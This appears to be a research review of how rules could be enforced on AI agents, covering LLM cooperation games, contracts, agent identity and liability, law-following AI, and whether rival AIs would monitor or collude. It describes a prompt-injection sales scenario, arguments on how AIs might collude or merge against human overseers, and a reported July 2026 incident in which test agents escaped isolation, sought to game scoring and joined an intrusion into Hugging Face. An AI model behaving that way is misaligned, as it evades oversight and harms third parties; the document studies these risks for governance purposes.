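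However, some of these groups had little free-riding for punishment to reduce. Only one of eleven models contributed less over time without punishment, as people do, and several were contributing nearly everything by the last round. Punishment could hardly raise contributions in those groups, but it could disrupt them. The results are therefore better evidence that models punish with little reason than that punishment fails against real free riders.

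Teo tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an older open-weight family. These groups had more room to improve, since their final contributions without punishment averaged 8 to 16 tokens out of 20. With punishment, contributions fell at every size, by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. The agents often punished the wrong members. At three of the six sizes, members who contributed more received more punishment, and only the largest model leaned towards punishing low contributors.

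Some human groups also punish generous members, often in revenge for earlier punishment. Teo found almost no link between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next, so the models weren't retaliating. Calling the punishment a "fee" or a "deduction" made no consistent difference. He cautions that the choice of targets varied a lot with model size and wording, and that his software counted unreadable answers as zero punishment.

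Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, tested peer punishment in a market that included cheats. Eighteen agents, all running on DeepSeek-V3 and instructed to maximise their own utility, each produced one of three goods and needed the other two. An agent could cheat by accepting a trade, taking the goods and delivering nothing. From round 51, Ng and Shen added simple programs that always cheated, and by the last 50 rounds these made up 16 of the 34 traders. The table shows the average utility of an honest agent.

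| Arrangement, added to free communication | Rounds 1–50, no cheats | Rounds 151–200, 16 cheats | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator that carries out trades for agents that ask it to | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Agents can drop trading partners and request new ones | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Central regulator with warnings, fines and suspensions | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Communication only | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
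| Contracts with a penalty for breach | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Complaints court with a filing fee | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Agents can pay to punish others | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Ng and Shen attribute paid punishment's last place to second-order free-riding, but that can't be the whole explanation. If agents had simply left the punishing to others, they should have earned about as much as they did with communication only. They earned 189 in the first 50 rounds, compared with 318 for communication only, and no cheats had arrived yet. Perhaps they did punish each other, which lowers the group's total by four units for every unit the punisher gives up, because the target loses three. Or the option to punish may have disrupted their trading in some other way. Ng and Shen ran each arrangement only once, so some of the smaller gaps in the table may be due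 to chance.

Letting agents drop partners worked much better. Honest agents earned about the same with 16 cheats in the market as with none, whereas their earnings fell by 11% when agents could only communicate. The arrangement that let agents drop partners also gave them public reputation scores. It resembles Hadfield and Weingast's boycott but requires much less sacrifice, because an agent with other partners to choose from loses little by avoiding a known cheat and also protects itself. The second-order problem is far smaller when punishing a cheat is also in the punisher's immediate interest.

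In an earlier experiment, *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public goods game. Each round, every agent chose between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group without sanctions. The agents' identities were reshuffled every round, so no agent could build a reputation or pursue a grudge.

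In the human study behind this design, about 93% of people had chosen the sanctioning group by the end. Llama-3.3-70B chose it 99.6% of the time and contributed 18.7 tokens out of 20, above the human average of 18.3. OpenAI's o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, chose it 28% of the time and contributed 5.4 tokens. Several other reasoning models also did worse than the conventional ones, though two of them had only one run.

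This division between reasoning and conventional models may already be out of date. Tewolde and colleagues tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in one-off dilemmas with no mechanism to support cooperation. These models almost always defected, with or without reasoning. However, Tewolde and colleagues told them to maximise their own points, while Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had given their models no goal.

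The cooperative groups in *Corrupted by Reasoning* also rarely punished anyone. People handed out 1.66 punishments for every reward, compared with 0.06 for Llama and none for GPT-4o. Rewards have the advantage of moving a token from one member to another without any loss to the group. But they may not restrain an agent determined to cheat, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues doubt that the models understood deterrence.

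### Retaliation in Diplomacy, and contracts instead

Researchers had studied broken promises between AI agents before language models became dominant in this field. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate, but nothing obliges them to keep their word. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (2022), Kramár, Eccles and colleagues built agents that could agree on joint moves, and these beat agents that couldn't. They then built agents that broke their agreements whenever that gave them an advantage, and these beat the honest agents.

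Next, Kramár and colleagues let the honest agents respond to a broken agreement by either refusing to negotiate with the offender or trying to weaken its position. The second response removed most of the advantage of cheating. When they trained an agent to exploit the punishers, it kept nearly all its agreements and broke a few late in the game, when its victims had little chance to retaliate. Punishing an offender also hurt the punishers, so they had a reason to stop doing it. Punishment did deter cheating, but it was retaliation, because only the victim of a broken agreement punished the offender.

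Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell took a different approach in *Get It in Writing*, where learning agents could sign binding contracts. One agent proposes payments that depend on what each agent does, the others accept or refuse, and the software makes the payments automatically. A prisoner's dilemma from *CoopEval* shows why this works. Both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner 0. If they sign a contract that makes a lone defector pay its partner 2, the defector ends up with 1 and the partner with 2. Each player then does better by cooperating, whatever the other does and even if they never meet again. No agent has to give up any of its own payoff to punish another, so there is no second-order problem.

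Tewolde and colleagues let language models write their own contracts and vote on them in four dilemmas. Average payoffs, on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates), were 0.07 with no mechanism, 0.59 when the same players met repeatedly, 0.70 with a mediator and 0.80 with contracts. When they then simulated users switching to whichever models earned most, average payoffs rose to at least 0.99 under all three mechanisms. They note that contracts can be unfair, since some designs divide the gains very unequally even though they rule out outcomes that are bad for the group as a whole.

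Contracts worked much less well in Ng and Shen's market, where they did worse than communication alone. Traders needed a new contract for each deal and often refused to sign or let the offer expire. The number of trades fell from 12,563 to 2,717. Agents also broke 21% of the contracts that came due, despite a penalty of twice the value of a traded unit. A contract is easy to write for a game with two possible moves and fixed payoffs, but a market with hundreds of separate deals needs many more contracts.

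Binding contracts don't remove the need for an authority either, because something has to enforce the payments. The software did this in these experiments, but elsewhere it would need a court, an escrow service or a platform. Ng and Shen's mediator, which ranked first in their comparison, also depends on such an authority.

Agents may be able to set up a central authority themselves. In *Artificial Leviathan*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024) put language-model agents in a world with limited food and land, where each day they could farm, trade or fight over resources. The agents fought at first, then began submitting to stronger ones in return for protection, and finally lived in peace under a single ruler. This closely follows Hobbes's account of how a sovereign arises. That account was almost certainly in the model's training data, so the agents may have been reproducing it.

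Bin Tareaf's results give some reason to suspect this. He changed the payoffs of a well-known bargaining game so that players earned more by departing from the usual human behaviour. Only one of twelve models fully adjusted to the new incentives. A more recent experiment, *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), has agents elect managers in a public goods game with punishment, so that authority comes from a vote instead of submission to the strongest.

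### Punishing on behalf of strangers

Without a central authority, enforcement depends on bystanders punishing agents that cheat others. *CoopEval* comes close to testing whether AI agents do this. In its reputation games, agents met a new partner every round and saw a record of that partner's last three rounds, so an agent that defected against a known cheat was usually punishing it for cheating someone else. Payoffs averaged 0.32, compared with 0.59 on the same scale when agents played the same partner repeatedly.

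The agents responded to bad records, defecting 80–100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round. But they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record, so a shared rule cannot explain all of their behaviour. Tewolde and colleagues analysed the agents' written reasoning in these games and found uncertainty about the other players in 58% of cases and reciprocity in none.

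Simple records also make an agent that refuses to cooperate with a cheat look like a cheat itself, because its refusal is recorded as a defection. A fuller record should solve this by showing whom each past partner had been dealing with, and how those partners had behaved before. But average payoffs fell from 0.32 to 0.23 when agents saw this extra history, perhaps because they handled long histories badly. People also tend to judge reputations by simple rules.

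A public ruling of the kind Hadfield and Weingast describe could replace this history with a single label, such as "breach" or "justified punishment". Tewolde and colleagues leave reputation systems with explicit social norms to future work. In some of Ye and Steinhardt's reporting schemes, a checker ruled on each report, but the software then removed the offender, so the other agents never had to give up a profitable trade to enforce the rule.

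A better test would combine public rulings with voluntary boycotts that require the boycotter to give something up. The outcome would probably depend on how long the agents expected to stay in the market, since an agent set up to make a single purchase has no future trade to protect.

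## What would it take to enforce rules on agents from different developers?

Even when an agent has no future trade to protect, the company that runs it usually does. Enforcement between companies therefore depends on tracing an agent to its operator, the person or organisation that runs it. Similar tracing tools exist for people, cars and websites, but few of the tools for agents work across company boundaries yet.

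Suppose company A sells refurbished laptops through a sales agent it built on a model rented from a large developer. A customer asks a shopping assistant run by company B to buy one. The sales agent slips an instruction into the product details, a trick called prompt injection. B's assistant obeys it and adds a €400 warranty the customer never wanted.

### One bad sale, from complaint to appeal

B's log shows that the line came from an agent named, say, LaptopDeals-7. The name helps only if it leads to someone a court or platform can hold responsible. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, call this identity binding. Somebody checks who the operator is, then ties that identity to the agent or its actions, much as a number plate ties a car to its driver. An intermediary can keep the identity private until there is a dispute. Existing tools do only part of this.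 A login token identifies an account to one service but can't connect an agent's activity across several, and many users may share an internet address. Chan and colleagues found no comparable way to authenticate the parties when two agents deal with each other.

Agents are also harder to identify than people. A can run a thousand copies of its sales agent, delete one after a complaint, and restart it the next day with the same memory and a new name. *Distributed Legal Infrastructure for a Trustworthy Agentic Web* (Chaffer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this identity shedding. The agent keeps its skills and money but loses its bad reputation, debts and sanctions. The paper proposes "soulbound" credentials, which are digital tokens that an agent cannot transfer. These would stop A from buying another agent's clean record, but A could still apply for a new credential, so the issuer would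 still have to check who is applying.

Törnberg concludes that accountability must rest on identifiable people or organisations that operate the agents, supported by records of what each agent did and which model it ran on. If complaints about every copy count against A, A can't escape them by renaming LaptopDeals-7. A could still close down and reopen as a new company, but that takes more time and money than renaming a program.

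Some agents will carry no ID. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to trace them without registering every agent in advance. An investigator places a distinctive marker, called a canary, in text the agent will read, and the vendor that supplies the agent searches its records for the marker. If the operator isn't hiding, a simple string of characters is enough, and in tests on real agents the search found it almost every time. If the operator filters or rewords incoming text, the investigator uses markers carried by the meaning of the text. These survive paraphrasing, and stripping them out makes the agent worse at its task. The method needs a vendor with records to search, so it offers little against a model someone runs on their own computer.

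Once the customer has traced A, somebody has to establish what happened. B's log shows what its assistant received, and A's log shows what its agent was told to do and what it sent. Each company controls its own log and may want to alter it. Ordinary computer security methods can expose such changes. Each agent signs its messages, and both companies deposit a cryptographic fingerprint of their logs with a third party during the sale. If either company later changes a line, its log will no longer match the fingerprint.

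Agents are easier to investigate than people in one respect. Kolt (2026) notes in *Governing AI Agents*, a law review article, that developers can have agents record their activities automatically and in detail. Developers can also read an agent's written reasoning, though this may not reflect how the agent really reached its decision. A's records also won't include the customer's loss. Chan and colleagues therefore want people and agents affected by an agent's actions to be able to file incident reports, especially about agents on private computers, which no intermediary can monitor.

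Next, a platform, an arbitrator or a court has to decide whether A's agent committed fraud, whether someone hijacked it, or whether B's assistant failed to tell a product description from a command. Law and economics mostly attribute a human agent's misbehaviour to motive, but Kolt argues that with AI agents the problem is often competence. A penalty may stop fraud, but an assistant that can't recognise an injected instruction needs to be fixed.

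Speed makes the decision harder still, because an arbitrator might take a week to rule, and A's agent could repeat the trick thousands of times before then. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) concludes that people often cannot supervise such systems in real time, so the safeguards have to be in place beforehand. For example, B could hold each payment for several days. Chan and colleagues also describe rollbacks, which void or undo an agent's actions. Two users could agree in advance to reverse a sale if an independent party finds that one agent manipulated the other. A rollback would work well for the warranty, but it can't undo a physical injury, and easy reversals may make developers and users careless.

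AI judges could keep up with the agents' pace. Kolt considers using agents to monitor other agents promising but potentially dangerous, because the monitors have the same weaknesses as the agents they monitor. A sales agent that can manipulate a shopping assistant may be able to manipulate a judge built on the same model. Törnberg suggests choosing AI reviewers of scientific papers from different operators and model families, and recording each reviewer's opinion before it sees the others. The same precautions would suit a panel of AI judges.

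If the ruling goes against A's agent, the sanction only works if it affects someone who cares about it. Kolt considers the traditional options of dismissal, penalties and damage to reputation. Switching off LaptopDeals-7 does little if A has copies of it, and the other sanctions do little to deter an agent that doesn't care about them. A designer could make the agent care, but an agent that cares about its own money has a conflict of interest with its operator, and one that cares about its freedom has a reason to resist being switched off.

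The sanction therefore has to fall on one or more of the three companies involved: A, which ran the sales agent; B, which ran the assistant; and the developer that supplied A's model. Under agency law, the less control a principal has over an agent, the less likely it is to be liable for the agent's wrongs. If that rule were applied directly to AI, A would benefit from not supervising its agent. Kolt suggests asking instead who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. A could have checked its product text, B could have screened incoming messages, and the developer could have trained the model to refuse. This test identifies who should pay, but not how much each should pay.

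A also needs a way to appeal, since an attacker may have stolen its agent's ID. A platform can exclude A within seconds, but an appeal may take weeks, which is long enough to ruin a small seller. Törnberg wants decisions to be recorded with reasons and an independent body to have the power to overturn them, but warns that appeals can repeat the original bias if that body isn't really independent. Agents could also flood it with well-written appeals that take little effort to write. Chan and colleagues expect the same problem with incident reports and suggest tying each report to a verified identity. An older remedy is to charge a fee, but in Ng and Shen's simulated market, honest traders were worse off with a fee-charging complaints court than with no court.

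The offender escapes if any of these steps fails, so their probabilities multiply. Suppose the customer's side can identify the operator 80% of the time, and that usable records, a correct ruling and successful collection each follow 80% of the time. A then pays the fine in 0.8⁴, or 41%, of cases. To deter a €400 fraud, the fine has to be at least 400/0.41, or about €980. If identification succeeds only 20% of the time, the fine has to be about €3,900, which a shell company with €1,000 in the bank can't pay. Raising the identification rate to 40% would halve the necessary fine, whereas perfect collection would cut it by only a fifth.

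### Who can shut an offender out

Exclusion doesn't require collecting money from A, because a platform or trading partner can refuse to deal with it. The main proposals differ in who refuses.

Chan and colleagues leave enforcement largely to each service and trading partner. An agent would present an ID with certificates attached, for instance about which tools it can use or how it handles private data, and others could turn away agents that lack these certificates. A service could also build a separate entrance for agents, called an agent channel, and close it during an attack without locking out human customers. But an agent that can operate an ordinary website doesn't need the channel. OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, already worked by clicking, typing and scrolling in a browser.

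A certificate is also only as reliable as the organization that issues it. TrustArc, formerly TRUSTe, sold privacy seals to websites, often without checking their privacy policies. Chan and colleagues cite a 2009 study that found sites with the seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. They call this adverse selection, because the seal attracted less trustworthy sites.

A second approach puts the safeguards in the market itself. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) starts from the possibility that artificial general intelligence, an AI system able to do any task people routinely do, will first appear as a group of narrower agents. To write a financial report, one agent might coordinate while others search company filings, extract the figures and analyse them. None could write the report alone, so testing each agent's safety separately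 would miss what the group can do. The paper suggests watching for groups that regularly solve problems no member could solve alone, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of data. Single agents have become much more capable since 2025, so a group is now less likely to reach general intelligence first. Even if a single agent does, groups can still collude or fail together.

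Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of defence: the design of the market, the safety of each agent, monitoring, and regulation. If each layer independently missed one in ten harmful acts, all four would miss only one in 10,000. If they all failed for the same reason, they could all miss as many as one in ten. The paper therefore requires the layers' failures to be largely uncorrelated, which would be hard to achieve if the traders and their monitors all ran on copies of one model.

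Its market would also be insulated from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure. Agents would get outside data only through approved gateways, and people would check payments, code and messages before they took effect. These controls are hard to combine with the speed that makes agents useful, and *Virtual Agent Economies* acknowledges that a market with no connection to the human economy would have little value. Insulation can also fail. Törnberg recounts that in July 2026, about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests were supposed to work in isolation but found a way to communicate. About 700 of them took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

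Chaffer and colleagues want enforcement to follow an agent across platforms. Their framework has five parts: persistent identities, machine-readable rules, private adjudication, market measures such as insurance, and portability. A dispute would go to a decentralised tribunal modelled partly on Kleros, an online arbitration service. The ruling would stay attached to A's agent, and other platforms could act on it. Chaffer and colleagues compare this to maritime law, which has long allowed claims against a ship itself when its owners are distant or unknown. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a ship detained in port is worth something to a creditor, while holding one copy of a program gives the creditor nothing if A has another.

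Large buyers and insurers can enforce rules without a new tribunal. A government department or a hospital group can write into its contracts that suppliers' agents must carry a certificate, keep signed logs and accept arbitration, and drop suppliers that don't comply. An insurer can charge more for agents that cause more losses. If A's agent causes a €400 loss once in a thousand sales, the premium must cover at least 40 cents a sale. If A cuts the rate to one in ten thousand, that falls to 4 cents, so A saves money by fixing the agent even if nobody could prove fraud. Chan and colleagues suggest that records of how often human overseers reject an agent's actions could help insurers set prices, and that deductibles could keep customers careful. But one flaw in a popular model could produce thousands of claims on the same day, the kind of risk insurers find hardest to cover.

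| Design | Who can exclude an offender | What happens to an agent outside the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| IDs and certificates | Each service or trading partner; a certifier can also revoke a certificate | It deals with anyone who doesn't ask for an ID, or uses websites as a person would |
| Insulated market | The market's operator, at the gateway | It loses access to the market, and the market's safeguards don't cover what it does elsewhere |
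| Private adjudication with portable rulings | Every platform that recognises the ruling | It moves to platforms that don't |
| Large buyers | The buyer, through its contracts | It loses that buyer's business and can sell to others |
| Insurers | The insurer, by refusing or cancelling cover | It trades uninsured, and victims depend on what its operator owns |

Exclusion therefore works best against operators with something to lose. A well-known retailer needs to keep its largest customers and its insurance, but a fraudster who needs only one sale per name can ignore all five schemes as long as some customers' agents will deal with strangers. B can protect its own customers by making its assistant refuse sellers without an ID, but the assistant will then miss some bargains from honest sellers.

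### Building the law into the agent

Agents that refused to cheat would need much less enforcement. *Law-Following AI* (2025), an article on legal policy, argues that developers should design AI agents to serve their principals only within the law. It contrasts them with "AI henchmen", loyal agents that obey the law only when breaking it would be bad for their principal. In the laptop sale, a henchman would add the warranty if the expected fine was less than €400. A law-following agent would refuse to add it even if it could never be caught.

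Proposals to make agents obey the law were once limited to a few simple rules, because developers would have had to translate each law into code. Language models can read statutes and court decisions directly, so the article proposes giving agents a general disposition to obey the law instead. The proposal would impose legal duties on agents without giving them rights. Corporations offer a partial precedent. The law fines them for wrongdoing, but it also grants charters only for lawful purposes, lets courts dissolve repeat offenders and bars some people from acting on a corporation's behalf.

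The case for requiring agents to obey the law is strongest in government. A would-be dictator needs the cooperation of many officials, who may refuse illegal orders for fear of prosecution, but an AI henchman has no such fear. Lawsuits are a weak substitute because legal immunity often protects governments and their officials from paying damages. The article therefore favours testing agents for obedience to the law before a government may use them in high-stakes roles. Its case is less certain for private business, where it gives liability a larger role and considers disclosure rules as a milder option than prior approval. Yet it also expects demand for AI henchmen in business, since every legal limit on an agent is a disadvantage to its user.

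One objection is that most crimes require intent, and it is controversial whether AI systems have any. The article answers that courts already infer people's intentions from their conduct, and could infer an agent's from its instructions and written reasoning. Alternatively, the law could require only that the agent did the forbidden thing in circumstances where a reasonable person would have expected harm. This standard seems good enough for a rule against misleading product descriptions.

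A harder objection to answer is that nobody knows how to guarantee that an agent will obey the law. The article acknowledges that current training methods frequently fail, and that an agent may break the law even when its developer and user both want it to comply. Testing an agent before deployment helps only if it behaves the same way afterwards.

Making agents obey the law would create other problems. Agents would have to interpret unclear laws, perhaps by predicting what a court would decide if no one bribed the judge or hid evidence. One judge's ruling could change the behaviour of every law-following agent at once, so the article suggests randomly chosen panels of judges. Agents looking for lawful ways to reach their goals would also find loopholes faster than legislators could close them. In an autocracy, an agent that strictly followed the law could be an efficient tool of repression.

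Built-in compliance and outside sanctions fail in different circumstances, which is a good reason to use both. Sanctions work regardless of what goes on inside an agent, but they come late and can't punish violations that nobody detects. Built-in compliance keeps up with the agent and works even when nobody is watching, but only if the training succeeded and the operator chose an agent trained to comply. The written rule and the guard in the POLIS experiment differed in much the same way.

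Outside pressure can also give operators a reason to choose law-following agents. *Law-Following AI* suggests letting people cancel contracts that a henchman misled them into signing. Government agents could refuse to deal with any agent that can't prove it follows the law, and chips could run only certified agents. The last two measures work by excluding agents, so they need the same reliable IDs and honest certifiers as the schemes above.

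### What exists in late 2026

Agents from different companies can already work together. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects them to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets them exchange messages and tasks. Neither protocol establishes who is legally responsible for an agent. Bank identity checks and account logins identify a person or company, but only within one service.

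Developers monitor their own systems. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, the documents that set out how their models should behave, both prohibit illegal activity, but *Law-Following AI* found it unclear how well the models comply. Outside auditors have limited access to the leading companies' systems, according to Kolt. Civil society groups collect reports of AI incidents, but none of the reporting systems Chan and colleagues reviewed in 2025 committed a company or government to respond, and none collected reports from agents.

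A few projects go further on a small scale. Chaffer and colleagues report that AI agents have traded on a blockchain through a system called Virtuals Protocol since late 2024. Törnberg runs MoltJournal, a scientific journal for research by AI agents, which holds a persistent operator accountable for each agent, records which model produced each contribution and publishes a log of decisions. The journal can enforce these rules because it controls who may submit. Törnberg has not yet published results from it.

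Common agent IDs, shared registries, portable rulings and legal tests of agents before deployment are still proposals. Kolt also lists real-time surveillance and activity logs among others' proposals. Adoption will probably be uneven, because an ID is useful only when other parties recognise it. A company that has people review its agents' actions, and can reverse those actions, benefits even if no other company does the same.

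## Would rival AI systems check one another or join forces?

A developer that trains its agents to obey the law still has to notice when the training has failed, and agents act much faster than people can read their logs. One proposal is to have AI systems watch each other. Whether they would do so depends on what each gains by exposing another, how different they are, and how well each can predict the others. In the best-documented case so far, the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together and none alerted a person. But nearly all of them were copies of one model, so the case is weaker evidence about rivals than it seems.

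### Paying AI systems to expose each other

David Brin, a physicist and science-fiction writer, argues for rivalry between AI systems in WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*. He says that soon only AI systems will be quick enough to catch other AI systems cheating or lying. He would copy the way societies have restrained powerful people, by setting lawyer against lawyer and company against company in courts, markets, science and elections. He calls this reciprocal accountability. AI systems would earn rewards, such as memory or processing power, for reporting misconduct by their peers. Brin thinks the method could keep working after human regulators had fallen behind, because the AI systems keeping watch would improve along with the ones they monitor.

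The scheme needs separate individuals of roughly equal strength. Brin therefore wants every highly capable AI to keep a "soul kernel", an identifying core in one particular piece of hardware, even if most of its work runs elsewhere. Customers and rival AIs could query the kernel and refuse to deal with a system without one. A less capable system would need a more capable one to vouch for it. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?*, Brin also asks for diverse designs that compete openly and fairly.

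He doesn't define the courts for such systems and admits that he doesn't know whether the idea will work. In *Contemplating Artificial Intelligence* (2026) he adds that AIs could split into independent units at will, but might find it hard to keep the units separate enough to compete sincerely. He also accepts that every competitive system falls apart without regulations and that somebody has to write them, so the rivalry he proposes can enforce rules but can't replace them.

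Rewarding agents for reporting one another has its own problems. In Ye and Steinhardt's experiments, some agents filed false reports to get rid of competitors. If the reward is processing power, the most successful accuser would also become stronger than its peers, which would undermine the equality that Brin's scheme needs. A wrongdoer can also bribe a witness to stay silent.

Suppose an AI system gains 10 by stealing computing time. If someone exposes it, it loses the 10 and pays a penalty of 5. The first witness to report the theft earns 4. If there is only one witness, the thief would pay up to 15 for silence, so a bribe of 8 leaves both better off. A harsher penalty only makes the thief willing to pay more. A reward above 15 would outbid the thief, but any reward above 5 lets two systems stage a theft, report it and share the profit. Adding witnesses works better, because the thief has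 to pay each of them more than 4 and can't afford to bribe four. Bribery also requires trust, because a witness could take the payment and report the theft anyway.

In 2023, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, suggested a more organised arrangement in which cooperative AIs form a coalition to restrain any AI that defects. The members needn't be equal, but together they must outmatch the defectors and recognise them. A coalition that can overpower any single AI may also be able to overpower people, so the plan works only if most members already have acceptable goals.

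### Conditions that make collusion fragile

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that people can use highly capable AI systems without trusting any of them, provided the systems can't collude. He would divide the work that others imagine giving to one powerful agent. Some systems would compete to propose and criticise plans, people would choose among them with advice from AI, specialised agents would carry out limited steps, and other systems would monitor the work and report to people. He lists six conditions that help collusion and their opposites, which disrupt it.

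| | Helps collusion | Disrupts collusion |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that have to take part | Few | Many |
| Effect of a defector | Small, because partial collusion is enough | Fatal, because collusion fails unless it is complete |
| Similarity | Shared histories and objectives | Different histories, opposed objectives |
| Communication | Information can flow between any two systems | Information flows only through limited channels |
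| Decisions | Repeated, with actions that others can observe | One-off, with little that others can observe |
| Knowledge of the situation | All know these conditions hold, and know that the others know | Systems lack shared knowledge of what matters strategically |

Drexler expects developers to choose most of the right-hand column for practical reasons. Several different systems produce better proposals than one, critics find more errors if their objectives oppose the proposers', and a fixed model that treats each problem afresh gives stable results. He first published this expectation in 2019, and it now looks too optimistic. Many of today's agents keep notes, work for days and exchange messages, because those features make them more useful.

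A large group of AI reviewers could protect people well even if each is very unreliable, as long as they decide independently and any reviewer that refuses to join a deception tells somebody who can act. Suppose each reviewer of a dangerous plan would join a deception 90% of the time, and a single refusal exposes it. With ten reviewers, the deception would survive in 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of cases. With fifty, it would survive in about 0.5%.

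### Why more capable systems might cooperate anyway

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that this underestimates very capable systems. He replied to Drexler that if twenty AIs far more intelligent than people can all do better by cooperating than by betraying each other, people shouldn't expect to be able to make them betray each other. Each AI could work out how the others were likely to reason, and cooperate if it expected enough of them to do the same. He argued that people couldn't join the agreement because they can't predict AIs well enough. If they could, they could make a deal with a single AI and wouldn't need twenty.

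The payoffs from the components trade can show how well an AI must predict its partner's choice for silence to be the better option. Here, "cooperate" means keeping quiet about the other system's misconduct. Two silent systems get 3 each, two that report each other get 1 each, and a lone informer gets 5 while its partner gets 0. If an AI thinks its partner will make the same choice as it does with probability p, it expects 3p from silence and p + 5(1 − p) from reporting. Silence is therefore better when p is above 5/7, or about 71%. Two copies of one model with the same instructions could easily exceed that threshold, but two unrelated systems might not. Orthodox game theory rejects this reasoning because one system's choice doesn't cause the other's, so an AI that followed the orthodox theory would report in a one-off game.

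AIs with different goals could still join forces. Suppose two AIs want the same data centre for incompatible purposes, and people will switch both off if they find out. If control is worth 1 to each and being switched off is worth 0, both would rather secretly toss a coin for control, which is worth 0.5 on average, than be exposed. They would be indifferent only if their goals were exact opposites, so that each hated the other's success as much as it valued its own. Current training can't set goals that precisely. But if people could credibly offer an informer something worth 0.6, it would do better by reporting the plan. Whether AIs would report one another therefore depends largely on whether they have reason to trust people's promises.

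Drexler thought that dismissing a promising approach would take something like a theorem, not just a general claim about intelligent minds. Many AI systems perform a limited task and have no lasting goals, so a pact offers them nothing. Yudkowsky conceded that developers might keep relatively weak systems from cooperating, but asked what those systems could achieve before somebody built stronger ones. Drexler proposed having them design and build defences in advance. The two disagree more about whether useful AI has to consist of agents with long-term goals, and about how much time people would have, than about game theory.

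Wei Dai, a computer scientist known for an early proposal for digital money, argues that AIs could coordinate far more easily than people, for instance by merging. Two AIs would build a successor whose goals combine theirs and hand their resources over to it, leaving no separate parties who could later break the agreement. Suppose one AI controls 60 units of resources and the other 40, and a fight would destroy 20 units and give each a chance of winning equal to its share. By fighting, the stronger AI can expect 0.6 × 80 = 48 units and the weaker 0.4 × 80 = 32. A successor that weights their goals 60 to 40 would give them roughly 60 and 40.

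Intelligence alone is not enough for two AI systems to merge, because each must also be able to check that the successor has the agreed goals and that the other side has handed over everything. Today's language models have no explicit goal that another system could read and combine with its own, so merging in this sense is still speculative.

| Argument | Capability it assumes | Diversity it assumes | What the systems know of each other |
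|---|---|---|---|
| Brin: rivals expose each other | Roughly equal, and quick enough to catch each other | Separate individuals of varied design | Who each one is and what it did |
| Hendrycks: a coalition restrains defectors | The cooperative side is stronger | Most systems cooperate and a few defect | Which systems are defectors |
| Drexler: collusion is fragile | Any level, applied to limited tasks | Different histories and opposed objectives | As little as possible |
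| Yudkowsky: capable AIs cooperate | Far above people | Goals may differ, but aren't exact opposites | Enough to predict each other |
| Wei Dai: AIs can merge | Enough to design a joint successor | Goals differ but can be combined | Each other's goals and resources |

Brin and Drexler both favour rivalry between AIs, but Brin wants AIs to inspect each other's operations, while Drexler wants them to know little about their situation. An AI that knows enough about another to catch it cheating may also know enough to judge whether it would be a reliable partner. Designers could reduce this problem by letting a monitor read an agent's logs without letting the agent read the monitor's logs or send it messages. The monitor could still decide not to report cheating, but it would have no way to negotiate a deal with the agent.

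### A thousand agents that were supposed to work alone

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether AI can exploit software flaws. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what happened from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' own messages. They work for METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI.

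ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets can't be exploited in the required way. Agents given these targets looked for ways to cheat. On 8 July one of them realised it could leave messages for other agents in an internal service they all used, and asked for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting. By 13 July about 1,200 had taken part and sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the intrusion into Hugging Face. Most of them wanted to find out how the test was scoring them.

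The agents organised themselves quickly. One with a large budget sent out hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. Agents named owners for tasks, put holds on shared resources and let each other veto plans. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically, and at least 19 published keys for checking the signatures. This system resembled Brin's verifiable identities, but the agents used it to coordinate with each other instead of answering to people.

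The agents also did little free-riding, whereas many language models in earlier public goods games kept their points or wasted them on punishment. These agents shared discoveries that didn't help their own tasks, and some risked or ended their own runs to get information for the rest. When one hesitated, another urged it to honour its commitment because the result could save hundreds of others. Some of those that made sacrifices gave up less than it appears, because they already thought they had almost no chance of passing.

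More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the intrusion quickly joined in. Many acknowledged in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was outside the task, and a few questioned whether the attack was ethical. One argued that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part. War on the Rocks, a website on defence and strategy, reports that some agents refused. Wijk and colleagues describe one that stayed out because it considered the activity malicious. Another avoided interfering with Hugging Face's running machines but kept using stolen credentials.

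Agents did restrain each other at least once. One asked the group to approve or veto an email to the owner of a private dataset. Another vetoed it as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent dropped the idea, but the larger intrusion continued.

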